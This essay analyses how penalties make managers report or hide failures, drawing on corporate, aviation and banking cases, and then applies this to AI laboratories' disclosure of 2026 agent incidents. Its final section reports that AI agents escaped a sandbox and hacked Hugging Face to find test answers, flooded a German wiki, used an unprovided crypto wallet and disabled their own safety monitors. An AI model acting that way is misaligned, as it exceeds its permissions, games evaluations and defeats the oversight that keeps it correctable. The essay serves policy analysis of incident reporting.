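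In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors did not charge him over the security failure that had let hackers in. They asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that future defendants should expect time in custody. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

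A security chief who learns of a breach now has a clearer reason to report it, particularly if an investigation is already under way. But Sullivan broke the law by misleading a federal agency and hiding a crime, and an executive who keeps quiet about a corroded pipe may have done neither. The law also applies only to people who know about the problem, so a cynical executive has a reason to discourage staff from mentioning it.

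### When admitting a failure costs less than hiding it

Suppose a manager would lose a job worth $5 million to her if she admitted a failure, and would have a 30% chance of being caught if she hid it. If being caught would also cost her only the job, hiding the failure has an expected cost of $1.5 million, so she hides it. Admitting it becomes the better choice only if the total penalty if she is caught is more than $5 million ÷ 0.3, or about $16.7 million. In general, the penalty for a hidden failure must exceed the penalty for an admitted one divided by the chance of discovery.

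Few employers could impose a penalty that large, and a court might not, as Sullivan's sentence suggests. Reducing the cost of admitting the failure would have the same result. If admitting it cost the manager $1 million, the penalty for hiding it would need to be only about $3.3 million. But a lower cost would also weaken the deterrent against the failure itself, and schemes to protect people who report problems have to deal with this difficulty.

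Raising the chance of discovery has no such drawback. If that chance were 90%, a loss of about $5.6 million for hiding the failure would be enough to deter the manager who would lose $5 million by admitting it. A higher chance of discovery also makes hidden gambles less attractive, as in the modified version of DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

Differences in how likely failures were to be discovered probably explain much of the difference between the studies. OSHA's inspectors decided what to record, and mine owners could hardly hide citations already on a government website. In both cases, a manager who wanted better publicity had few options besides making the workplace safer. Chinese officials, by contrast, were reporting on themselves, and companies that suffered a cyberattack were often the only ones who knew. An AI laboratory may also be the only one to know when one of its systems misbehaves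 internally.

Regulators could therefore get more from publicity by checking the figures before publishing them. In China, for example, they might have compared reported road deaths with hospital and burial records. But Fisman and Wang suggest that the government may have cared more about avoiding public discontent than about the true number of deaths, which would have given it less reason to check.

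## Which forms of accountability encourage caution without encouraging gambling or hiding?

A penalty that makes a manager whose job is secure more careful may lead a failing manager to gamble, and one who has just found a leak to hide it. The table compares how dismissal for bad results and four alternatives would likely affect each of these managers. Most entries are predictions from theory, because researchers have rarely tested how these forms of accountability affect safety.

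| Design | Manager whose job is safe | Manager close to dismissal | Manager who has just discovered a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for bad results | Avoids risks that would soon show | Tempted to gamble | Tempted to hide it |
| Judging how managers decide | Careful, if someone checks the real work | Can stop a failing project and keep the job | Can admit bad luck, but may hide a bad decision |
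| Deferred pay and clawbacks | More careful about slow-building dangers | Has more to lose, but often not enough | Tempted to hide it until the money is safe |
| Protected reporting | Perhaps slightly less careful | Little change | Reports it, if the scheme covers the conduct |
| Graduated penalties | About as careful, if admitting a failure still costs something | Has a reason to stop, unless poor results would cost the job anyway | Reports it, if hiding it is likely to fail |

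### Judging the decision instead of the result

A board can judge managers by what happened, which is outcome accountability, or by how they made their decisions, which is process accountability. Suppose a refinery manager finds a corroded pipe in November and would miss her annual target if she shut the plant to replace it. A board that looks only at results will dismiss her for repairing the pipe, but one that examines her reasons can see that the repair was right and keep her, so she has no need to gamble on the pipe lasting until January. The UK's rules for senior bankers work partly this way, since regulators ask whether a manager took reasonable steps.

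Psychologists have studied the related question of how people treat a failing project that they chose themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million for development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students who had chosen a failing line themselves gave it far more of the new money than students who had inherited it.

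This tendency is called escalation of commitment. It differs somewhat from gambling for resurrection because the students had no jobs to save. They may have wanted to justify their first choice. A manager who approved a faulty design might defend it for the same reason, even if her board would forgive her.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more willing to abandon losing projects. The most effective were making a bad result less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people by their decision process. Judging them by results tended to make them commit more. The minimum target is easy to apply to safety. A refinery could decide, before anyone has a record to defend, to shut down any pipe whose wall has worn below a certain thickness.

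But the evidence for process accountability has replicated poorly. Later researchers repeated the comparison with materials as close as possible to the originals, then again with a larger sample and a stronger form of accountability. Neither kind of accountability had any effect in either attempt. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) also found no effect of either kind on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

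Staw's original finding has held up only a little better. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same story to 365 people, who put more money into whichever product line looked more promising. The study left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their first choice. That step may have been part of why the students stuck with their choice, and executives constantly have to justify theirs.

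Other attempts have been more favourable to Staw's result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported it. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people responded differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. People probably do stick with their own failing decisions sometimes, but the effect seems too unreliable to base a system of penalties on.

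Companies can also pass the decision to someone who has no earlier decision to defend. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) concluded from banking data that changing top managers led banks to back away from failing commitments, which fits the finding that new chief executives recall more products.

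Process accountability may have a separate advantage when something nearly goes wrong. In research by the psychologist Tetlock and a co-author, people who had to account for their decision process put less money into investments that had nearly failed than people judged only on results. A near miss at a refinery usually counts as a good result, so a manager judged on results has little reason to examine it. However, the people judged on process also put more money into investments that had nearly succeeded, which could be a mistake if those investments came close only by luck.

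The main practical objection to judging managers by process is that they can complete the paperwork without doing the work it records. If a bus company's owners judge its manager by her inspection records, she may make sure that every form is signed but not that the brakes are safe. The forms would then protect her after a crash, so she might take less care than if the owners judged her by whether crashes happened. Sending a mechanic to measure some of the brake pads would help.

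People who judge a decision also find it hard to ignore how it turned out. Brazel and co-authors (2016) found that auditors who had good reason to investigate further got less credit from their supervisors if the extra work turned up no error. Our refinery manager could get the same reaction if engineers later decided that the old pipe would have lasted another year.

### Keeping money at stake

A dismissed or retiring executive has little stake left in the job, but could still lose money if the company holds back part of each bonus for several years and cancels it after a serious failure. A clawback goes further by recovering money already paid.

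Suppose a chief executive will retire in a year. Skipping maintenance would raise her last bonus by $20,000 and create a 2% chance of a serious accident over the following five years. If she keeps all her pay even when an accident happens after she leaves, she has no financial reason to pay for the maintenance. If an accident would cancel $2 million of her deferred pay, skipping maintenance would lose her $40,000 on average, which is more than the bonus would gain her, so she pays for it.

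Deferred pay does much less to change the refinery manager's decision. If her job is worth $1 million to her and the pipe has a 5% chance of bursting, waiting until January gains her $950,000 on average. The same $2 million of deferred pay would reduce that gain by only $100,000. She would need more than $19 million in deferred pay before she would repair the pipe and accept dismissal. Deferral can therefore stop a manager from chasing a slightly larger bonus, but it rarely outweighs the fear of immediate dismissal. The bonus for surviving a shared disaster, discussed earlier, also relies on money that a careless manager would lose.

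After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments required banks to defer bankers' bonuses. By 2021, UK rules required banks to defer the bonuses of important risk-takers for three to seven years and allowed clawbacks for seven to ten years. The rules affected 1,746 employees at Barclays alone, according to Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021).

Rules that require pay to be deferred or clawed back can backfire because shareholders can rewrite the rest of the contract. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose chance of failure depends for years on how careful its manager is, which shareholders can't observe. The shareholders want too much risk because lenders expect the government to rescue the bank and so lend to it cheaply. They choose how careful they want the manager to be, then write the cheapest contract that achieves it.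 A deferral rule makes some of those contracts more expensive. It makes the bank safer only if it adds more to the cost of a contract that induces little care than to the cost of one that induces more.

For example, the cheapest contract for a moderately careful manager might pay a bonus after three years, and the cheapest for a very careful one after five. A rule requiring companies to wait at least four years makes moderate care more expensive but doesn't change the cost of great care, so the shareholders have a reason to ask for more care. A ten-year minimum makes both more expensive. It adds more to the cost of great care, because great care usually requires a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to defer. The shareholders then ask for less care than they would without the rule.

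The moderate rule works reliably only when the manager has good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of the pay package, so shareholders who want more care have to tie the bonus to the bank's survival over a longer period instead of making it bigger. If the manager has poor alternatives, shareholders can also get more care by paying a bigger bonus, and the rule may make that more expensive. The rule's effect then depends on how quickly careless decisions lead to bank failures, which a regulator may not know.

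In this model, compulsory clawbacks help only if they cover salary as well as bonuses. Shareholders who have to wait four years before paying a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long. If the manager has good offers elsewhere, shareholders also replace part of the bonus with salary, which a clawback limited to bonuses can't recover.

Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders fund more of the bank, so that they lose more if it fails and write contracts that encourage managers to be more cautious. Compulsory liability insurance might have a similar effect at a refinery if the insurer charged careless owners more. But their model is about managers who do what shareholders want. Where managers also hide dangers from shareholders, changing the managers' own pay may matter more.

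Companies outside banking have also adopted clawbacks. About 60% of S&P 1500 companies had them by 2013, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016). *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that clawbacks made share returns less volatile, partly because managers invested and borrowed more conservatively. The study used several methods to allow for the possibility that cautious companies were more likely to adopt clawbacks. Zhang's *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior* found a similar fall in risk at 228 financial companies between 2007 and 2012, although markets also calmed down after the crisis in that period.

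As with the studies of job insecurity, volatility is a poor measure of whether companies carry out safety inspections. Clawbacks often apply when a company has to correct its accounts, but managers can raise profits without falsifying anything by cutting useful spending. Chan et al. (2015) found that companies spent less on research after adopting clawbacks, and attributed this to pressure to meet profit targets. Other researchers think the cuts removed wasteful projects. Managers could also cut maintenance to meet profit targets, and the company would not have to correct its accounts.

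Companies also rarely use clawbacks. From 2004 to 2019, American companies corrected their accounts 6,736 times, including 500 cases of alleged misconduct, but researchers could match only 15 of these corrections to a clawback. Pay that the company still holds is easier to take away. John Stumpf, the chief executive of the bank Wells Fargo, forfeited more than $40 million when he retired during a scandal over fake accounts.

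Deferring pay may also encourage hiding. An executive who discovers a slow leak a year before her bonus is due has a reason to keep it quiet for that year. A long clawback period weakens this motive because she would have to hide the leak for longer.

### Protecting people who report

American aviation offers people limited protection in return for information. In 1975 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which invites pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and anyone else to report hazards, including their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them. NASA removes the names and sends the identifying part of the form back as a receipt, keeping no copy unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has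 run the system.

The receipt is valuable if the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way. Suppose a pilot drifts from her assigned altitude, reports it to NASA, and later hears that a controller noticed. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
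- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA applies the exclusions strictly. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that a pilot's conduct had not been deliberate but denied the waiver because the conduct had not been inadvertent either. A pilot who isn't sure whether her conduct was inadvertent may still report, since NASA won't pass her name to the FAA unless there was an accident or a crime. Lawyers for the pilots' association AOPA wrote in *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat* that they recommend the programme widely.

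Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the programme has prevented. Counting reports wouldn't be enough, because more reports can mean more openness rather than more mistakes, as Edmondson found in hospitals. The programme also started nationwide all at once, so there is no obvious comparison group.

Shackelford notes that some people see it as a "get out of jail free" card. A pilot who knows that filing a form will spare her a suspension might check her altitude less often. The five-year condition limits this risk, because a violation that the FAA records but does not punish can still rule out a waiver for the next one. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to be careful, since they are on the aircraft. A chief executive protected in the same way would usually be far from the refinery and so would not share the physical danger.

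Critics also object on grounds of justice. The family of someone killed in an explosion may think it wrong to spare the person responsible in return for information, even if the information would save other people. Aviation partly avoids this conflict by excluding accidents from its protection, which therefore mostly covers mistakes that hurt nobody. Companies could protect managers who report near misses and leave them open to punishment after a death. But then a manager would lose the protection when investigators most needed her account. A compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using her report against her but let them charge her on other evidence.

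### Charging less for prompt disclosure

Graduated penalties can encourage honesty without fully protecting managers. A manager who promptly admits a failure receives a penalty, but one who hides it receives a much larger one. Similarly, a company that voluntarily discloses a violation to the FAA can receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* traces the policy to 1990, when the FAA hoped that companies would report violations before inspectors found them, which would also reduce the inspectors' workload.

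A larger discount for admitting a failure weakens deterrence more. Suppose a manager faces a $5 million penalty for a failure and has a 50% chance of hiding it successfully, so trying to hide it costs her $2.5 million on average. If admitting it cost $2.4 million, she would come forward and would still have almost as much reason to be careful as she would without the discount.

Leniency for managers who admit failures does not always weaken deterrence much. If the penalty were $5 million but the chance of discovery were only 10%, hiding a failure would cost a manager $500,000 on average. Cutting the penalty to $450,000 for admitting it would be a 91% discount, but it would give up little deterrence and would reveal the failure. Managers should get little or no discount for failures that nobody can hide, such as explosions.

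A strict deadline can undo the benefit of a discount for early disclosure. Suppose the discount expires after ten days, and the manager panics and says nothing for two weeks. Admitting the failure now costs her the full $5 million, so she is better off hiding it for good. If late disclosure cost $2.45 million instead, she would pay a little more for having waited but would still be better off admitting the failure. The penalty should rise the longer she waits but stay below what she expects to lose by continuing to hide it.

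The offer also has to address the risk of losing her job, because a smaller fine gives her little reason to report the failure if the board will dismiss her as soon as it finds out. Severance pay could reduce her loss from being dismissed, but the evidence that it makes executives disclose bad news sooner is mixed.

A company can't disclose problems it hasn't noticed, even if the regulator offers leniency. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) let aircraft manufacturers disclose problems voluntarily, but Boeing's trouble with its records of removed parts continued for years afterwards.

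### What the designs cost, and how to test them

Judging a manager's decisions takes more expertise than reading a profit figure. A board may need independent engineers to tell whether a manager was right to postpone a repair. Deferring managers' pay raises the total pay bill because managers prefer money sooner. If a manager values a dollar in five years at 75 cents today, the company must promise $4 million in five years to replace $3 million now.

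Protected reporting requires an organisation that people trust with their names, and one leak could destroy that trust. Graduated penalties require a promise of lighter punishment for executives who admit failures, which is hard to keep. After a fatal accident, the public will want the full penalty even for an executive who admitted her part in it, and a prosecutor may agree. Executives elsewhere would then conclude that they are better off not admitting failures.

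Studies of these designs have measured how people divide imaginary budgets or how much share prices move, but not whether fewer people get hurt. Protected reporting would be the easiest to test. A regulator could introduce it at a randomly chosen half of a large group of refineries and have inspectors count overdue repairs and unsafe equipment at all of them. If reports rose at the protected refineries and inspectors found fewer hazards there than at the others, the scheme would be working. If reports rose but hazards were no lower, managers would be reporting problems without fixing them.

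## What must AI laboratories disclose after a failure, and what have they disclosed?

In 2026 several AI laboratories found that agents they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Agents are AI systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no human help. Outsiders could rarely see these failures, so the laboratories' managers faced the choice described earlier between admitting a failure and trying to hide it.

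In the most serious known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

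| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Outside researchers published a report on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
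| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic published its own findings on 30 July |
| Meta's test incident | During testing before a release | By late August | Meta announced it in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
| Google's incident | May | By the time of a newspaper report | Google confirmed it after the report |

OpenAI stayed silent longest about the incident in which agents took over a wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a dormant site for German software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about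 the incident for weeks and said nothing.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, itself announced its breaches, which happened during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. This doesn't necessarily mean its managers were more honest than OpenAI's, because they published nine days after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack, when another admission would attract less blame. Meta's announcement also followed the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This timing fits Grenadier and colleagues' model, in which managers drop their bad projects together when an industry-wide shock gives them cover.

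A more innocent explanation is that OpenAI's announcement prompted the other laboratories to search their own records. Google said nothing about its incident until a newspaper called. Its managers may have been hiding it, or they may have thought it too minor to announce.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

A late disclosure looks like concealment only if the company already knew about the failure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, counts the days from the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and that on 20 July staff found evidence linking the company's agents to the attack and told Hugging Face the same day. If this is right, nearly all of the ten days passed before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

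But the company had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found evidence of unauthorised control over a piece of internal software, took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Eight weeks passed between the May warning and the public announcement.

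OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not see at the time how significant the agents' communications were. California's attorney general later alleged that the company "ignored or missed" the signs. The difference between ignoring and missing them matters because a heavier penalty might make managers heed a warning they would otherwise ignore, but it would do less about one that nobody understood.

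The Medicare case involves both kinds of delay. OpenAI took roughly two months to discover the access, then 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it found out.

The volume of data to review probably explains much of the delay in discovering incidents. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and had said that this could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By October its reporting page listed 19 incidents, most from May or June. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată*, which cites Fortune, describes four that the company published in one week. OpenAI had found three of these only in August or September. In one, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used it to buy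 something it needed for its task.

Early announcements can also be wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to limited internal data and was still assessing the effect on customers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company published a much fuller account on 27 July, then corrected it on 30 July because the account had linked the wrong outside group to the test software. A company that waits two weeks may avoid blaming someone who did nothing. It may also need time to close a security hole before criminals read about it, which is why OpenAI told the software's maker about one flaw on 6 July, well before it told the public anything.

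These are good reasons to delay a full public account, but weaker reasons to delay a private warning to the victim. A laboratory can tell a health department that an agent has been in its portal before reading all 50 petabytes.

OpenAI instead attributed its silence about the wiki to the industry's lack of standards for reporting such incidents. The company wrote that it was "past time" to define some, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. Its later disclosures were faster. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that on 3 and 6 October, agents doing internal coding work disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, 17 and 14 days later.

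Outsiders could hardly have discovered those two incidents, so OpenAI's disclosure of them is evidence against the suspicion that it admits only what others are about to reveal. They were also less damaging to admit than a break-in, because no other organisation had been a victim.

Managers can also be at fault for slow discovery. Those who expect to be blamed for whatever a search finds have a reason to search slowly or assign too few people to it. Better monitoring would have shortened most of the delays in the table, and managers decide how much to spend on monitoring.

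### Who checked the company's account?

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's warnings comes from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its findings and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two research organisations published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

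OpenAI limited what the outside researchers could examine. Fortune reports that they could look at events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May. Mission Local also reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

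Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but poor evidence about the managers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". The air accident investigators who examined Boeing could trace a problem with its records back ten years because Boeing did not control the scope of their investigation. No American agency has an equivalent role for AI.

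A company that fears lawsuits has reason to limit a review in this way, since anything reviewers write about its managers may later appear in court. It also has reason to control which employees talk to reviewers. OpenAI has since dismissed two employees who took part in the investigation, for reasons they dispute, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

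California has found it hard to learn more. In the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General says that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

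OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, over four times the 19 incidents on its public list in October, though the two figures may not count the same things. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that many may never have reached an outside system. Without a list of the 80 cases, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which ones did.

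### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require reports of serious AI incidents. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

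The attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", a state official told a hearing in August, according to Mission Local. The definition mostly covers incidents that have killed or injured someone, or in which a "catastrophic risk" has come true. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) explains that, for a risk to be catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

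OpenAI's agents carried out such a cyberattack, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover the break-in. That is a serious gap, because an industry can learn about a danger from near misses, such as an oil leak that doesn't catch fire, before anyone is killed.

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to incidents during training and testing. A company that has already disclosed such incidents has little to lose from this rule, and its record might look less unusual if its rivals had to report theirs.

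New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a much shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

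| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European code deals well with incomplete early announcements. A company sends a short first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI has signed the code, but The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit its categories of security breach or serious harm.

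Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual third-party audits, after opposition from companies including OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

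The company pays all the fines in the table. None of the three laws makes an executive personally liable for failing to report an incident, unlike the UK's rules for senior bankers. An executive who lied to investigators could still face prosecution, as Uber's security chief did.

Whistleblowers could reveal what a company doesn't report, but SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin points out that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees in other jobs. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving messages for each other might not be protected. European law protects a wider group, including contractors, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's general labour law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial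 danger to public safety.

SB 53 also requires companies to follow their own published safety plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claims that OpenAI may have broken this rule by releasing its latest models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the state fines companies for breaking such promises, some may respond by promising less.

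The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. An external auditor could find incidents that managers would rather not disclose, but a company that withheld records from the auditor would violate only a voluntary commitment.

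### Is it cheaper to admit a failure or to hide it?

SB 53's fines apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum of $1 million for a violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A laboratory with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that amount in about 13 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same laboratory would be $1.2 billion.

Suppose that this laboratory has had an incident it is legally required to report, and that it would lose $100 million in customers and legal costs if the public found out. If it hides the incident and someone discovers it, it pays the fine as well. By the rule given earlier for managers, disclosing is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is greater than

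public loss ÷ (public loss + fine)

With a fine of $1 million, disclosing a failure would be cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of discovery exceeded 99%. With New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation, the chance would have to exceed 97%. With the maximum European fine, it would have to exceed only about 8%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real European threshold would be higher, but even with a tenth of the maximum fine it would be about 45%.

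California's fine looks less inadequate because companies report to the state, not to the public. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The state will publish only annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

If a private report costs the laboratory $100,000 in lawyers' time and doesn't affect the chance that the public finds out, a $1 million fine for not reporting makes reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. But a private report gives customers and investors nothing to act on, so it creates none of the outside pressure that seems to have made American workplaces and mines safer.

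The company also has to trust the state with its report. Like NASA, which collects pilots' reports, California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't punish anyone. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the office or the attorney general may pass reports to other parts of the government. The attorney general also enforces the law. If the laboratory thought that a report had even a 1% chance of provoking a lawsuit costing $100 million, the report's expected cost would rise from $100,000 to $1.1 million. That exceeds the maximum fine, so hiding the failure would be cheaper even if discovery were certain.

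The chance of discovery varies widely between incidents. Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the attack and stopped it within days. The German wiki was open to anyone, but the posts began in May and attracted no public attention until September. An agent that only reads data and leaves may never attract public attention, and an agent that misbehaves inside the laboratory's own network has no outside victim to complain.

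Even victims who detect an intrusion may not know who caused it. Hugging Face published its notice without knowing that the attacker was OpenAI, and might have taken much longer to find out if OpenAI had not come forward. A company that hides an incident can therefore hope that the victim will blame ordinary criminals.

The reporting deadlines do little about incidents that a company hasn't found. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a laboratory can avoid the deadline by never reviewing its records. The aviation reporting programme's rule is better because its ten days can run from when a pilot should have known about the mistake. OpenAI's June alert would have mattered more under a similar rule for AI. Regular audits of the kind Illinois requires would also help, by making laboratories more likely to discover incidents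 that no victim will report.

### Does early disclosure earn leniency?

Reactions to OpenAI's July announcement were mixed. OpenAI (2026) published it with a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, who said he was grateful for the company's collaboration. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that some observers praised OpenAI's frankness, but David Krueger, who founded an AI safety campaign group, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." A coalition of 15 states later demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

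California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing, which would be unfair competition, and that the testing was a public nuisance. KPBS reports that the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office the complaint's most striking figure, the 80 losses of control.

Managers at other laboratories could conclude that if they admit a failure, the admission will be used as evidence against them. OpenAI's spokesperson encouraged that conclusion by saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem every major laboratory has found. He also said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

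But California accuses OpenAI of both losing control of its agents and disclosing too little. The state alleges that the company obstructed its investigation and, according to KPBS, discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If those allegations are true, the lawsuit is partly a punishment for hiding information, and the safest course for a rival would be to disclose more than OpenAI did. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

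The penalty is also very uncertain. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the complaint, the total would be $400,000. But Californian courts can count a violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled customers would mean a penalty of $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The complaint names no executive, although it leaves room to add up to 100 more defendants.

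OpenAI's candour could still reduce what it pays, because a Californian court considers how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was when it sets such penalties. The European Commission considers a company's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. Under either arrangement, a manager cannot know in advance how much an early confession would save. The FAA's offer of a letter of correction instead of a fine is clearer.

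California could offer something similar when it settles or wins the case. If OpenAI paid much smaller penalties for the incidents it had already published than for those it had withheld, other laboratories would have a financial reason to publish theirs. If the penalties were the same, those laboratories' lawyers would probably advise them to say as little as the law allows.

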